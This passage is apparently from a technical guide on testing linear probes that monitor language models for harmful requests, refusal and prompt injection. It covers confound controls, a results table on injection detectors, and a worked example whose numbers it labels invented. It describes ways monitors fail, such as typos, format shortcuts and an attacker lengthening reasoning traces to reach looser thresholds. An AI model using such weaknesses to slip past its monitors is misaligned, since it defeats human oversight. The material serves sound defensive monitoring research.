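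Shuffled labels can also show how much of a score comes from picking the best layer. The researcher shuffles the training labels, repeats the whole search over layers and sites, and records the best result. Noël's meaningless directions came close to some published scores, which shows why this check matters.

Another control is to run the same procedure on an untrained model. One experiment tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate datasets, and AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialization. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so a probe can separate two datasets that use different words.

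When a language model reworded the test prompts, early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. In another test, the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones but had harmless content, and the untrained model scored close to chance.

A high score at initialization shows that the dataset is easy to separate, though the finished model's probe may still use a more relevant feature. A low score doesn't show that the probe detects the intended property, because training also improves a model's representation of topics and formats, which the probe could be using instead. Few developers release early checkpoints, so researchers will usually have to probe a randomly initialized copy of the same architecture.

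### Changing the position or the template

To test whether a probe relies on token position, researchers can score the fixed probe separately within bins of relative position, as Jeong and colleagues did. Each bin should also have a baseline that predicts from position alone. Binning by relative position doesn't control for trace length, because the halfway point may be token 200 in one trace and token 5,000 in another. Researchers should therefore also bin traces by length.

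Researchers can change token positions directly by padding harmful and harmless prompts with the same neutral text at the start. They vary the length of the padding and check whether the fixed probe's scores change. Renumbering the tokens without adding any would not work in a model with rotary encodings, because the distances between tokens would stay the same.

However, no padding is certain to be neutral. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested filler text unrelated to the task and reports that, from layer 15 onwards, a probe for task information was more accurate with a filler of animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. Comparing several fillers of equal length helps separate the effect of position from the effect of the words.

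A template test follows the same pattern. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes fitting probes once with a default prompt, then applying them unchanged to a shorter version and a more explicit one. For a chat template, the researcher would change the template text around the request, keep the request the same, and record both AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold.

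A drop may mean that the unfamiliar template confused the model, so the researcher should also check the model's answers. A probe can also pass this test while relying on format, because the swap changes both classes in the same way.

### Crossing format with the label

The most direct test for a format confound is to put harmless content in the suspicious format and harmful content in the ordinary one. For each injection that used a particular formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath built a clean twin, which is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which has the same formatted block with a harmless notice inside. They also tested the attacker's request as plain text, and harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

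The table compares classifiers of the same type trained on two sets of data. The matched data adds clean runs with their twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. The figures are medians over the six models at the default threshold.

| Share flagged | Standard data, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Matched data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 6% |
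| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 97% | 96% | 58% |

With the standard data, the probe flagged nearly everything that looked like an injection. This could not be seen in the ordinary evaluation, where both probes had an AUROC of nearly 1.00. Scores were lower overall in new applications, so the default threshold still missed many plain-text attacks, as the last column shows.

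Correcting each shortcut required its own counterexamples. In a separate comparison, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the twins.

Vocabulary can be crossed with the label in the same way. Jeong and colleagues tested their probe on passages containing words typical of a different reasoning operation. AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B, so the probe still worked despite a few misleading words. Crossed cases are among the best evidence, but they test only the features the researcher thought to cross. In Kale and Vishwanath's familiar applications, for example, the attacks reused account numbers and email addresses, which may have helped the probe.

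### Subtracting the confound

When new data isn't available, researchers sometimes residualize, which means predicting the hidden state from Z and keeping only what is left:

r = h − (AZ + b)

They fit A and b on the training data, then train a new probe on r. The method is safest when Z and the label are only weakly related. Suppose one entry of h tracks the label and is otherwise unrelated to Z, and its class averages differ by Δ. If Z has correlation ρ with the label in a balanced dataset, the difference that remains in r is

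Δ × (1 − ρ²)

If Z has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, residualization leaves 75% of the genuine signal, and at 0.9 it leaves 19%. When Z equals the label, none of the signal remains, so residualization could not settle the question for Sahoo and colleagues. A fall in accuracy after residualization is therefore hard to interpret unless Z varies within each class. Residualization can also remove too little, because a linear prediction misses any curved dependence on Z.

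### Random directions in steering experiments

Steering can show that a direction affects the model's output, but a large enough push in almost any direction will do that. Researchers therefore compare it with random directions of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues used N = 20 of them and calculated

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where k is the number of random directions that did at least as well. Their p-value of 0.286 means that five of the twenty did. With 20 directions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a convincing result needs more of them.

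Random directions are a weak baseline. Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with any given direction the model uses. Directions built from shuffled labels, or from a suspected confound such as formality, are a stronger baseline. Even if steering along the probe's direction has a clearly larger effect than these baselines, that shows only that the model responds to the steering. The model may not use that direction in ordinary operation.

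### Matching the site to the purpose

The table gives a starting point for each of five purposes, and its last column lists the support for the choice of site. Most of the proposed tests are inferences from confounds found in other experiments.

| Purpose | Site | Main confound | Test to run | Support for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the request | Last instruction token, or a few tokens later | Final word or punctuation | Add typos; cross format with label | Experiments without reasoning traces |
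| Forecast refusal | Ends of sentences in the trace | Harmfulness of the request | Score harmful requests only; add a request-only baseline | Experiment on five reasoning models |
| Track intent during reasoning | Highest-scoring window of tokens so far | Trace length | Compare harmless traces of different lengths; use position bins | Partly inference |
| Detect a settled answer | Pool of the trace so far | The question itself | Add a question-only baseline; compare attempts at one question | Experiment on two reasoning models |
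| Audit a finished trace | Pool of the whole trace, plus the closing delimiter | Trace length and forced endings | Add a length-only rule; score inserted delimiters separately | Mostly inference |

The results of Zhao and colleagues favour reading the last instruction token when judging requests, but readings near the end of a message are sensitive to typing errors. David and colleagues read the token that closes the user's turn and added about three small slips per message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe's catch rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so the problem would be easy to miss from AUROC alone.

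A typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore appended a short fixed suffix to a copy of the conversation and read the probe there, so the reply to the user was unaffected. This reduced the loss from typos to 0.6 percentage points, whereas training the probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points.

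A suffix could create a different problem, because a probe that reads at a later token may measure refusal more and harmfulness less. Developers should test the suffix on harmful requests that the model accepts before using it in a harmfulness monitor.

The last prompt token is a good place to forecast refusal in chat models that answer immediately, but for reasoning models the table suggests probing within the reasoning trace. Probing at the token just before the answer may be even more accurate, but by then it is too late to cut the reasoning short.

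For tracking intent, experiments support maximum pooling on reasoning traces and short windows on long prompts. The idea that combining the two would work on long traces is an inference from these results.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator runs a model with thinking tags and wants to flag requests for help with serious harm. Some requests hide their purpose, for example in a code that the model deciphers as it reasons. All the numbers in this example are invented.

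The operator collects 5,000 harmful requests and writes a harmless twin for each, with the same subject, format and approximate length. Reviewers label the intent of each request and ignore the model's response, so that the "harmful" label doesn't depend on whether the model refused. The model writes its own trace for every request, and the operator saves the token IDs. The operator keeps twins and paraphrases together when splitting the data, and uses 60% of the pairs for training, 20% for choosing the site and 20% for one final test. The operator also uses 100,000 ordinary conversations, checked to be harmless, to set thresholds, and a separate sample of ordinary conversations to compare sites.

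The operator trains a separate probe for each of four candidate sites, because reusing one direction at every site would be risky. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that hidden states at intermediate tokens have their own class averages and spread. Before looking at any results, the operator commits in writing to choosing the site whose probe catches the most harmful requests among those the model answered, at a 1% false-alarm rate, provided that it beats the surface baseline by at least 0.05 on the twins.

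| Site (invented results on the selection data) | AUROC against ordinary conversations | AUROC against twins | Caught among harmful requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | 0.91 | 0.64 | 12% |
| Last instruction token | 0.95 | 0.83 | 52% |
| Last prompt token | 0.97 | 0.78 | 24% |
| Highest-scoring 16-token window in the trace | 0.97 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Closing delimiter | 0.98 | 0.81 | 35% |

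The rule selects the window. Ordinary AUROC would have selected the closing delimiter, where the probe in this example does well mainly by detecting that the model is about to refuse. On the final test, the window scores 0.86 against twins and catches 57%, a small drop that is normal after choosing the best of several options.

The window's score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with trace length. A single threshold of 2.6 gives a 1% false-alarm rate overall, but most of the false alarms occur on long traces.

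| Trace length in tokens (invented results) | Share of harmless traces | False alarms at a threshold of 2.6 | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 40% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 35% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| 2,000 to 8,000 | 20% | 2.0% | 2.8 |
| Over 8,000 | 5% | 5.5% | 3.2 |

The thresholds in the last column work for finished traces, but a live monitor can't choose among them because the trace's final length is still unknown. If it applied each threshold in turn, a long trace would have four chances to raise a false alarm. The operator can instead set a threshold for each of the four stages so that only 0.25% of the harmless traces that reach a stage exceed its threshold there. At most 1% of all harmless traces then raise an alarm. Only 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations reach the last stage, and 0.25% of those is about 12 traces, so the last threshold will be imprecise.

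Setting thresholds by stage also limits one kind of evasion. An attacker can get a higher threshold at the end by making the model write a very long trace, but the early part is still checked against the lower one. The argument for these thresholds is based on arithmetic and on the false alarms that Kramár and colleagues saw with long prompts, not on a trial with reasoning traces.

Later, a software update adds a line with the date to the chat template. The operator takes 2,000 saved requests and first replays the old traces after the new prompt, which isolates the template's effect on the hidden states. Then the model writes new traces, because the template may also change what it writes. The total number of alarms only falls from 100 to 98, but 30 of the old alarms are gone and 28 are new. That makes 58 changed cases, compared with 14 between two runs with the old template, so the update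 has changed which requests the monitor flags. The operator resets the thresholds on fresh harmless traces, repeats the comparison with twins, and retrains the probe if its lead over the baseline has fallen below 0.05.

The case-by-case comparison follows a recommendation in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which studied the effects of batch size and numerical precision. For probes that read the prompt, changing these settings changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand. Once the model was generating text, small rounding differences sometimes changed the words it produced, and then the verdicts changed too. Comparing only overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

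### What to report

- The model, the template version, the reasoning setting, and whether the model wrote the text itself.
- The layer, tokens and pooling rule, with the number of alternatives tried.
- How the data was split, and which part was used to choose the site and the thresholds.
- The strongest surface baseline, the margin and when it was fixed, and the gain from adding hidden states.
- Scores within questions and within bins of position and length, with the number of cases in each.
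- Results on crossed cases, listed separately for each type.
- Catch rates and false-alarm rates at the actual threshold, by trace length.
- The number of individual verdicts that change after a new template or software version.
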